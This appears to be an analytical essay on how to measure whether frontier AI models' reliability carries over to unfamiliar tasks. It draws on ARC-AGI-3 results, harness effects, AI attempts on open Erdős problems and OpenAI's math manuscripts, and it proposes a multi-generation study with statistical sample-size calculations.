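When it launched the test, ARC Prize (2026) announced: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person gets full marks. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. From ARC Prize's published game logs, OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but its estimate is more credible than Alberto's claim that people reliably score above 90%.

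The human baseline has also changed. At launch, it was the second-best of the ten first-time players. The April revision of the technical paper describes an upper-median baseline instead. The best launch score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the original paper and 0.50%, for Opus 4.6, in the revision. In September, ARC Prize compared Astra with the median player among those who had completed each level. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than that player on 96% of levels.

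For example, suppose ten players finish a level in 12, 15, 18, 20, 24, 28, 30, 35, 40 and 50 actions. An agent that takes 24 would get full marks against the median of 26, but only 39% against the second-best player, who took 15. Astra's result therefore shows that it played more efficiently than a typical successful player, but not that it would have beaten the launch baseline as often. Its average saving of 51.7% per level suggests that it would have done well against either baseline.

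Astra also cost far more than human testers. Its best run cost about $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### Wrong theories of the game

Before scores rose, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how the two models were failing, using 160 replays and reasoning traces from the public games. On the private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote a strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and then had a person check the findings.

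The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not what it was for. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a bucket to the right angle and dip it in paint to reproduce a small target picture. By its fourth move, Opus had identified the key that rotated the bucket, and by its sixth, the key that poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan, and it scored 0%.

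The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 interpreted cd82 as a sand simulation or as Flood-It, a game about spreading colours. It mistook ls20, which is about combinations of keys, for the arcade game Breakout. The models built whole theories on these resemblances, rather than using them only as starting points, and spent their moves testing features that the games didn't have.

A model could complete a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but the first level tolerated this mistake, and Opus finished it in 37 actions. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered. A test that counted only the first level would have recorded a success without showing whether it would carry over to the next level.

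GPT-5.5 and Opus had nearly the same score but failed differently. Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 more often came up with the right idea but did not commit to it. In ar25, for example, it noticed the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### The same models with a better memory

The standard harness may have caused some of this indecision. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still look up its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

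OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol by using its own harness, which kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the history with a summary when it grew too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI had not retrained the model, so the lower score had understated what it could do.

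A player who has to work out the game again at every move might well change its guess from Tetris to Pong, as GPT-5.5 did. But ARC Prize based its analysis of GPT-5.5 on separate runs that encouraged the model to describe its thinking openly, and those descriptions could have served as a partial memory. Lost memory is also a poor explanation for Opus 4.7's mistakes, since in ka59 it held on to a false theory for too long.

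In September, ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The standard one let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserved its private reasoning between moves and used compaction. ARC Prize tried each harness with six settings for how much the model should reason:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
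| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The technology site TNW argues in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's 96.7% with effort set to "none" best shows how much the harness matters, because it is 34 points above the score with the standard harness at maximum effort. That is a fair comparison of settings, but it does not mean that Astra solved the games without test-time reasoning, since it could still write out its working in its visible replies over hundreds of moves. The run cost $23,457, more than any other run with the Provider Adapter.

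Visible working might also explain why Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. That harness kept visible replies but discarded private reasoning, so a model that reasoned in its replies would have had more of its earlier reasoning available. ARC Prize has not tested this explanation.

The Provider Adapter results are also the closest thing here to repeated runs. Astra scored nearly perfectly on the same set of games six times, though with a different setting each time. A system that solved these games only some of the time would be very unlikely to do that, so Astra appears to be dependable as well as capable in this format and with this harness.

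### Is a harness help or a fair condition?

According to The Decoder, Chollet argues for a minimal harness on the grounds that ordinary people can play these games without instructions or tools, so a general intelligence should not need special help either. ARC Prize still holds that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, in which the model has to choose what to write down.

This is a good argument against giving a model strategies for the games, but a weaker one against preserving its reasoning, because people do not forget their plans after every move. In that respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test than the standard harness is. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models because it tests them all under the same conditions.

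The two kinds of score are easy to mix up. According to TNW, many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. Astra is far ahead under both conditions, so better memory does not explain its lead. With reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, and Astra scored at least 96.7% on private ones that ARC Prize designed to be harder.

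Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a warning that Astra's record scores depended on "heavy prompt optimization". This does not match ARC Prize's description of the Provider Adapter, which changes how the system handles its history and contains no advice about the games. According to TNW, any developer can use the same features of OpenAI's service.

A more elaborate harness, described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), had GPT-5.5 write its theory of each game as a Python program. The system checked whether the program reproduced everything the agent had observed, had the agent simplify it, and used it to plan moves. GPT-5.5 fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% on average. This can't be compared directly with its 0.43% on the private games, which are harder. Still, the method requires what ARC Prize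 found missing in the replays, a theory of the whole game that the agent tests against the evidence. The harness contained no information about particular games, but its designers built it for games of this kind.

Astra seems to need less of this help. ARC Prize found that it devised a compact notation for rules, positions and plans in the notes it chose to carry forward. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added combat rules and a model of the moving patrols. ARC Prize cautions that PRO-LONG results are not comparable with those of its human testers, who had no such tools.

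#### 97.1% on one game and 0% on another

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University let the model use Python code to search its own history. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness on a variant of the game TR87, and 0% without it. On BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

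The Decoder describes the first of these, TR87, as a known environment, and ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses do not carry over from games their designers have seen to games they have not. But TR87 is not among the three games named in the technical paper. If it was new to the Duke researchers, their harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. That would show uneven transfer rather than preparation that works only on known games, and it would be a less clear example of local reliability than the usual account suggests.

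Preserving reasoning had a much more even effect across games. Astra lost at most about 3% of the available score over a whole set of private games, so it can't have failed many of them the way Opus failed BP35. The difference may come from the model as much as from the harness.

### Which scores are first-exposure scores?

The format and 25 public games had been available for months before Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%, so those are not first-exposure scores. The same is true of the July scores of Sol and Opus 5 if their developers had begun work on the format by then. The December 2024 version of o3 had trained on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and ARC-AGI-2 kept a format that developers had known since 2019.

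The scores from March 2026 come closest to showing how models do on first exposure, but ARC Prize had released three games in a preview in July 2025, eight months before the launch. The harness also discarded the models' reasoning. It is therefore uncertain how well the models of early 2026 would have done on first exposure if the harness had kept their reasoning.

Astra's scores arguably deserve more credit than the strict definition of first exposure gives them. Each private game has its own mechanics, and ARC Prize deliberately made the private set different from the public one. To check that two games were distinct, it considered whether one program could solve both. If that program was less than about half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, two 200-line solutions total 400 lines, so a shared program of 150 lines would suggest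 that the games were too similar. By this standard, Astra met many new sets of rules, but in a format that its developers knew.

The check would miss some of what the games have in common, though, because it compares programs that solve a game whose rules are already known. Much of the difficulty is in discovering the rules, and the same routine could work well for that in every game: try each key once, record what moves, look for a display that resembles a target, then test one guess at a time. A model could learn this routine from practice games whose rules have nothing in common with those of the private set.

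### General ability or practice with the format?

Scores on all three tests started very low and ended high. Local reliability predicts this pattern, but the refinement view can also explain it if each rise came from broader abilities that happened to show up on the test in use at the time.

The low starting scores are weaker evidence for local reliability than they seem, because ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for current AI. If models had already passed a new test, ARC Prize would not have released it as ARC-AGI-3. The scores show that models still had serious weaknesses in March 2026, but not how well they would have done on a typical new kind of task.

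There is good reason to suspect that targeted practice contributed to the climbs. ARC Prize's technical paper describes how a developer could have a model invent lookalike puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles could cover the format so densely that the hidden puzzles would contain little that was new to the model. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. It cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's numbering of colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. This shows that the model had learned about ARC data, but not how much that helped, since the public puzzles and discussions of them had been on the internet for years.

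A much smaller model better shows what practice can achieve. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch only on ARC data. With two attempts at each puzzle, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, not far below the 82.8% that o3 had reached on the public set with its lighter setting. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved only about 17%. The company is reporting its own result, but a network trained only on these puzzles clearly doesn't have general ability, so a high ARC-AGI-1 score is possible without it.

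Nobody has published an equivalent result for ARC-AGI-3, and the mechanics of its private games overlap little with those of the public ones. But the games suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the software detects when a player completes a level, and developers can generate practice games automatically. ARC Prize can keep specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect what a company trained its model on, so it can't tell how much Astra practised on such games.

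ARC Prize has an academic panel to audit its testing, which helps protect the hidden games and keep the scores accurate, but the panel doesn't settle the question of practice either. Five AI companies sponsor the foundation, though its refusal to endorse OpenAI's claim about AGI is some evidence of independence.

Sol's improvement is the best evidence here for general ability. Its score nearly tripled when OpenAI let it remember its own reasoning, without any further training, so it must already have had the skill. Sol may have acquired that skill by practicing on similar games, but OpenAI also cites its success in games that look quite different. One was a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game was only partly new, because the first *Slay the Spire* was already well known.

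If Astra's leap reflected a large general gain, the model should also have improved much on other kinds of work, but the results there are mixed. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the composite index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, the same as the model it replaced. It did much better on long projects but worse on banking support and scientific programming. Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of the index the next day, so the tie may partly reflect the old version's limits. Astra also never solved 147 of the Thinkingbox office tasks, and other models solved most of those at least some of the time.

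A main challenge in ARC-AGI-3 is working out a goal that nobody has stated. A later version of Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have similar trouble at work. In November, thezvi complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is a blogger's impression of a different model, and a person's intentions are much less definite than a puzzle's goal, but we would expect this sort of gap if skill at inferring goals in games did not carry over well.

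ARC Prize's position lies between the two readings. It called Astra's result "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", but it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also said that such narrow games with fixed goals do not reflect how open-ended the real world is. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the foundation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

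Astra's results show that reasoning models can discover the rules of a new game and play it well, although it was natural to conclude from the scores in March that they couldn't. The results also make it unlikely that Astra merely memorised the public games. But practice at exploring small grid games could account for much of its success, and none of the ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how it would do in a format that OpenAI had never seen.

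A new format would help, and by March 2026 ARC Prize had begun work on a fourth test and planned a fifth, according to TBPN Digest (2026). After Astra's result, the foundation wrote that it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Such tests would differ from ARC Prize's earlier ones because most people could not do the work in a few minutes, or at all. In 2024, Chollet wrote that we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A fourth test that was hard for everyone would not show whether that point had been reached.

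## Attempts on open research problems

Mathematics already has plenty of problems that nobody has been able to solve. A model can't have memorised the answer to one of these, and its developers can't have built the answer in, so a correct solution is good evidence that the system worked something out.

Before crediting an AI with solving an open problem, somebody has to know that the problem is really open. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that GPT-5 had only found existing research. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had marked them "open" because he didn't know of a solution.

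Later successes were real. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company published ten more results in August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many. Without that number, readers can't calculate the success rate, which would be far higher if OpenAI had tried 20 problems to get those ten results than if it had tried 10,000.

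### A list fixed in advance

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". To supply the denominator, Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fixed a list of problems and reported every result. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open Erdős problems because he considered them especially interesting and difficult. Anyone who settled one of them could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal.

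One of the conjectures is about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

To solve a task, a model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. The checking software compares the statement with a trusted copy and allows only Lean's standard axioms, so a model can't succeed by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and worked without human help or internet access.

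A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Astra also disproved the conjecture about subset sums, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this because the attempt cost $405, nearly twice the intended amount. The software allowed the overspending because they did not know Astra's prices when they ran it.

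### Solving some problem and solving a given one

Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of solving each of 4,000 open problems. It will solve four on average, and it has a 98% chance of solving at least one. That is enough for a company that wants to announce a breakthrough, but a mathematician who needs the answer to a particular one of those problems will nearly always get no answer.

Consistency concerns the given problem, and measuring it requires repeated attempts. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, with varying setups and larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000:

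| Problem | Subject | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Graphs that are nearly two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Sets with different subset sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Graphs that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 56 conjectures had between two and five completed attempts each, 172 in total, and Astra solved none of them.

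Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7%, and ten of the 14 successes were on just two problems. Its successes were similarly concentrated in the Thinkingbox office tasks. If it had a 7% chance on every conjecture, it would solve any particular one six times out of six in about one of every seven million sets of six attempts. The number of attempts per problem was not fixed in advance, but that can't explain so large a difference.

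The repeated attempts also strengthen the comparison with the other models, because a score of two out of 68 against zero could easily be due to chance. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, never spending more than $300. The other four models all failed both, so Astra was probably better at these two problems and not just luckier.

Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also use three. These results are some of the best evidence for the refinement view, because they suggest that a reasoning model can be fairly dependable even on a problem that no person has solved. But the samples are small. Six successes in a row are compatible with a solve probability as low as 61%, and four in a row with one as low as 47%.

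All the successes on the other three problems cost more than $300, so a larger budget may turn some failures into occasional successes. But Epoch AI changed the budget, the setup and the number of attempts together, so these results can't show how much each contributed.

An open problem may also be of a familiar kind. Mathematicians and AI companies had been trying models on Erdős problems since 2025, and Lean proofs suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Bloom warns that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. Astra's two dependable successes are therefore compatible with local reliability, meaning reliability within a familiar area, in this case mathematics.

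### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts include claimed solutions to well-known problems and partial progress on others.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the 372 results, about a third, came with code that a computer could check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. OpenAI had promised to keep adding such proofs, which may explain the increase. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the arguments, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long.

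Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof. Nobody had carefully checked most of the other manuscripts by then, so the three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) don't establish the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

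A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven noteworthy and only one formally verified.

OpenAI said that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, but the actual solve rate could be higher, because the model may have solved problems that were left out. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. The rate could also be lower, because some of the published results are partial and some may be wrong. Sutherland has asked for the list of problems that the model failed to solve, but OpenAI has not released it.

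It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had generated these questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. If they are right, the 4,000 may include questions the model selected because it had already found a possible approach to them. Generating such questions would be useful in research, but success on them would be poor evidence of how well the model handles problems that other people bring.

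OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model and reproduce the results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture as two exceptions to the usual procedure.

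Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, one run per problem can't show whether the model would solve the same 372 problems every time or has a 9% chance of solving each of the 4,000. If it has a 9% chance on each, a second run would solve a mostly different set. OpenAI could easily report how much the two sets overlap, and that would be more informative about dependability than another few hundred solutions.

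### Why a failure does not show a ceiling

Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. It may need only an overlooked trick or mathematics that does not exist yet. A conjecture may even be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case every system will fail.

Later solutions show that inferring a limit from Astra's failures would have been risky. Astra had failed every attempt at 63 of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, so at least 12 of those 63 had been solved by then. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

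Bloom's list is also a rough check on that release, because OpenAI did not choose the 68 problems. Even if its unreleased model solved all 17, that would be only a quarter of the list. But OpenAI has not disclosed whether the model tried the other 51, so that fraction can't be treated as a success rate.

Some failures may have more to do with translating proofs into Lean than with finding them. The model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the paper could cite but that Lean's library did not contain. Astra could therefore have found correct arguments for some of the conjectures but run out of money while translating them into Lean.

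The First Proof project removes some of the uncertainty about how difficult the problems are. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not published, so every problem has a solution and the answers are not available to memorise. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems in the first round, in February 2026. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade.

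A failure on a First Proof problem is more informative, because at least one person has solved the problem. It still doesn't show that the system would fail again. Seven out of ten is the combined result of four systems, so a single system's chance of solving each problem could be much lower. Repeating the experiment many times would also take a lot of referees' time, because they have to read every new proof.

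### Research without an automatic check

Most research has neither a Lean proof nor a single right answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Another run, using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, ended similarly.

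Two case studies can't establish a success rate. The judges had also worked on the same questions, so they were well placed to notice poor decisions but may have favoured their own approach. Still, the experiment separates two abilities that a mathematical benchmark combines. An agent can dependably write code that runs and finish its experiments, yet choose experiments that don't answer the question. An automatic check of the code would have counted that work as a success.

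OpenAI's figures for its own research support the same conclusion. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks OpenAI's agents completed had still needed human intervention. If OpenAI's 35% success rate covers the same tasks, the agents completed fewer than 18% of them without help. OpenAI measured this itself, on tasks its staff had chosen to give to agents, so the rate could be lower on randomly selected research tasks.

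The need for intervention also makes the 35% hard to compare with the results on Erdős problems, where Astra worked alone. A researcher who redirects an agent halfway through may be correcting a small slip or supplying the main idea. A count of successful tasks doesn't distinguish between the two, although only the slip is a failure that a more consistent model might avoid by itself.

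## A test that would tell the outcomes apart

None of the experiments so far combines repeated runs with kinds of task that developers had not seen. A study that did both, over several generations of models, could distinguish between the refinement view, the ceiling view and local reliability. It would need about 120 new task families, about 2,000 hours of human testing and a training experiment at the end.

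### Building the families and keeping them sealed

Each family needs its own format as well as its own rules. The games in ARC-AGI-3 share a format, so practice at exploring grids could help with all of them. One family could be a card game with a hidden scoring system, and another an invented archive whose filing rules the solver has to infer from examples. Several teams should write the families separately, since puzzles written by one team may share patterns. Each family also needs a program that generates and grades tasks, so that researchers can later run new tasks from the same family.

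The teams should fix the list of families before running any AI on them, to avoid selecting tasks because they are hard for current models. They also should not drop a family because practice on another family helps with it. The refinement view predicts such carry-over, so excluding it would bias the study against that view.

A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every task as soon as testing starts. Researchers can therefore use each family of tasks for only one round of first-exposure scores, and must then treat it as known. They would divide the 120 families at random into four batches of 30, so that the batches are about equally hard on average. They would use one batch in each of three rounds and keep the fourth for the training experiment.

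Before any model is tested, ten people who have never seen a given family of tasks should each try 20 tasks from it in random order. Across all the families, that comes to 24,000 attempts, or 2,000 hours at five minutes each. The attempts show which tasks people can solve and how hard they find them. People improve with practice over 20 tasks, while a model normally starts each one afresh, so the fairest human benchmark is how people do on their first few tasks.

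Human testing also exposes faulty tasks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) presents 580 service tasks with emotional customers. A manual review of every task found 101 that needed correcting. A person then completed selected tasks that every model had failed in all its trials. In the proposed study, people would attempt every task, and researchers would remove the unsolvable ones before seeing any model's results.

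### Fixing the harness and the budget

The researchers should also fix the tools, memory, time limit and spending limit in advance. All models would use a common harness and, on a third of the families, also one that their developer had supplied before learning anything about the tasks. The second harness is needed because scores can depend heavily on the harness, as Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. If scores rise from one generation to the next in only one of the two harnesses, the improvement depends partly on the harness.

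Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list other ways the set-up can hide ability. Adding a missing tool often improves performance by more than 10%. When a time limit cuts runs short, a slightly more efficient agent can score much higher than a slower one. They also cite cybersecurity agents whose performance kept improving as token use grew by orders of magnitude. The study should therefore repeat a sample of tasks with ten times the budget.

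### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system succeeds in 29 independent trials out of 29. If its true success rate were 90%, it would do this only 4.7% of the time, so the result supports a rate of at least 90% at the 95% confidence level. Supporting 99% takes 299 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, the required number of trials rises to 46 for 90% and 473 for 99%.

What counts as an independent trial depends on the claim:

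| Claim about the system | To support 90% | To support 99% |
|---|---|---|
| It solves this task | 29 runs of the task | 299 runs of the task |
| It solves tasks from this family | 29 tasks, one run each | 299 tasks, one run each |
| It solves tasks of a new kind | 29 families, one task each | 299 families, one task each |

A batch of 30 families is therefore just large enough to support a claim of 90% dependability on new kinds of task, and only if the system makes no mistakes. A claim of 99% would need more families than the whole study has. Even then, it would apply only to the sort of families these teams invent, because nobody has a complete list of kinds of problem to sample from at random.

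### Reruns are not new tasks

Running 30 tasks ten times each is not a valid way to reach 299, because repeated runs of the same task tend to get similar scores. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The variance in its scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. The share between tasks is 0.143/0.183, or 0.78, which is also the correlation between two runs of the same task.

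With r runs per task and a correlation of ρ, n runs are worth

n / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 300 runs on 30 tasks, that is 300/(1 + 9 × 0.78), or about 37. Even an unlimited number of runs on those 30 tasks would be worth only about 38. The standard error of the average score is 7.8 points with one run of each task and 7.0 with ten. If the researchers spent the 300 runs on 300 different tasks, it would be 2.5 points.

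The correlation differs between models and tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) reports results for Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox's hotel bookings that imply a correlation of about 0.43. At that level, 300 runs on 30 tasks give about as much information as 62 independent runs. In the paper's simulated example of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

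Repeated runs are still necessary, because one run per task can't show whether a system fails the same tasks each time. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers including some who worked on the Princeton reliability study ask the US standards institute to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

### Variation between families, tasks and runs

Milletarì and Kundu arrange results in a hierarchy of scenarios, tasks and runs, with scenarios such as retail or banking at the top. They derive the error for runs within tasks and then apply the same step again for tasks within scenarios. With task families in place of scenarios, the variance of the average score is

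V_family/F + V_task/(F × T) + V_run/(F × T × R)

for F families, T tasks in each and R runs of each task. V_family measures how much average success differs between families, V_task how much it differs between tasks in the same family, and V_run how much the outcome differs between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the last term, while more families reduce all three.

The next table compares four ways to allocate 6,000 runs. It uses the between-run variance of 0.040 from Sediqin and colleagues and splits their between-task variance of 0.143 into 0.043 between families and 0.100 between tasks within a family. The split is a guess, and estimates from a pilot study would have to replace it.

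| Families | Tasks per family | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 6.9 points |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 4.0 points |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 6 | 10 | 2.5 points |

The proposed study uses the second design in each round because writing each family takes a lot of work and 20 tasks per family are enough for a usable estimate. The tasks have to be cheap to run. Each ARC-AGI-3 game cost about $340 in Astra's best run, and at that price 6,000 runs would cost about $2 million.

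### Repeating the test as models change

The researchers would first run a company's current model on the first batch. When its successor came out, they would run both models on the second batch, which neither had seen, then repeat this with the next successor and the third batch. Running both models on the same families removes much of the chance variation that comes from which families a batch contains. If the newer model's gain over the older one varies by about 10 points between families and 20 points between tasks in a family, the standard error of the gain is 2.0 points. It would be 5.7 points if each model were scored on a different batch.

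The researchers would publish each batch of task families after its round so that developers could train on it. Later, the researchers would run the newest model on new tasks from the families in the first batch. If it scored higher on these than on tasks from fresh families, the gap would show how much of its dependability is limited to known kinds of task. A small gap would be hard to interpret, though, because the developer might not have trained on the published families.

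A rise over the generations could also come from a better base model or a method the company has not disclosed. The last stage of the study controls for this by training one model under known conditions.

### Training on some families and testing on the rest

By this point the researchers would have 90 used families and 30 that are still sealed. They would train copies of an open-weight model on 10, 30 and 90 of the used families, giving each copy the same total amount of training. Another copy would get that amount of training on ordinary mathematics and code, to show what extra training does by itself. They would run each copy ten times on every task in the sealed families, on their own computers, and compare the results with the model's results before this training. They would also test the copies on new tasks from the families used in training.

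Earlier experiments on transfer used a few artificial tasks and did not measure pass^k on a family left out of training. The main question here is whether the gain on sealed families keeps growing as the number of training families rises from 10 to 30 to 90.

Measuring both pass@k and pass^k would show which kind of gain has occurred. Milletarì and Kundu did this analysis for the Qwen3.8-27B model that Li and colleagues had trained on office tasks. The model's pass@1 was nine points higher after training, but the original and trained versions did not differ significantly in pass@5 and were almost equal in pass@20. Pass^k appeared to improve. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mostly made the model succeed more consistently on tasks it could already solve.

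Of the 54 tasks that the untrained model had never solved, the trained model also failed 35 in all twenty runs. It solved the other 19 at least once, but that doesn't establish new ability, because a model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing it in all twenty runs. The average success rate rose, but the rate on individual tasks rose for 291 and fell for 126.

Milletarì and Kundu report a gain of 9.3 points on hotel bookings, with a standard error of 1.1. The 1.1 matches their other figures only if variation between runs is the sole source of error. It therefore applies only to their 104 tasks, and a claim about booking tasks in general would need a wider margin.

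### What each outcome predicts

| Measure | Refinement view | Ceiling view | Local reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-exposure pass@1 | Rises with each generation towards the human level | Levels off well below the score on familiar families | Stays low, or rises much more slowly than on published families |
| First-exposure pass^10 | Rises and closes in on pass@1 | Levels off with pass@1, perhaps close to it | Low on new families, high on published ones |
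| Share of tasks never solved | Falls towards zero on new families | Stops falling, even with more attempts and longer reasoning | Stays high on new families and falls once developers train on them |
| Spread between families | Narrows as weak families catch up | Stays wide | Wide, with high scores mainly on families that resemble the training tasks |
| Effect of training on other families | Grows with the number of training families | Small, or soon levels off | Close to zero |
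| Effect of training on the same family | Large | Not part of the view, which concerns new kinds of problem | Large, up to near-perfect dependability |

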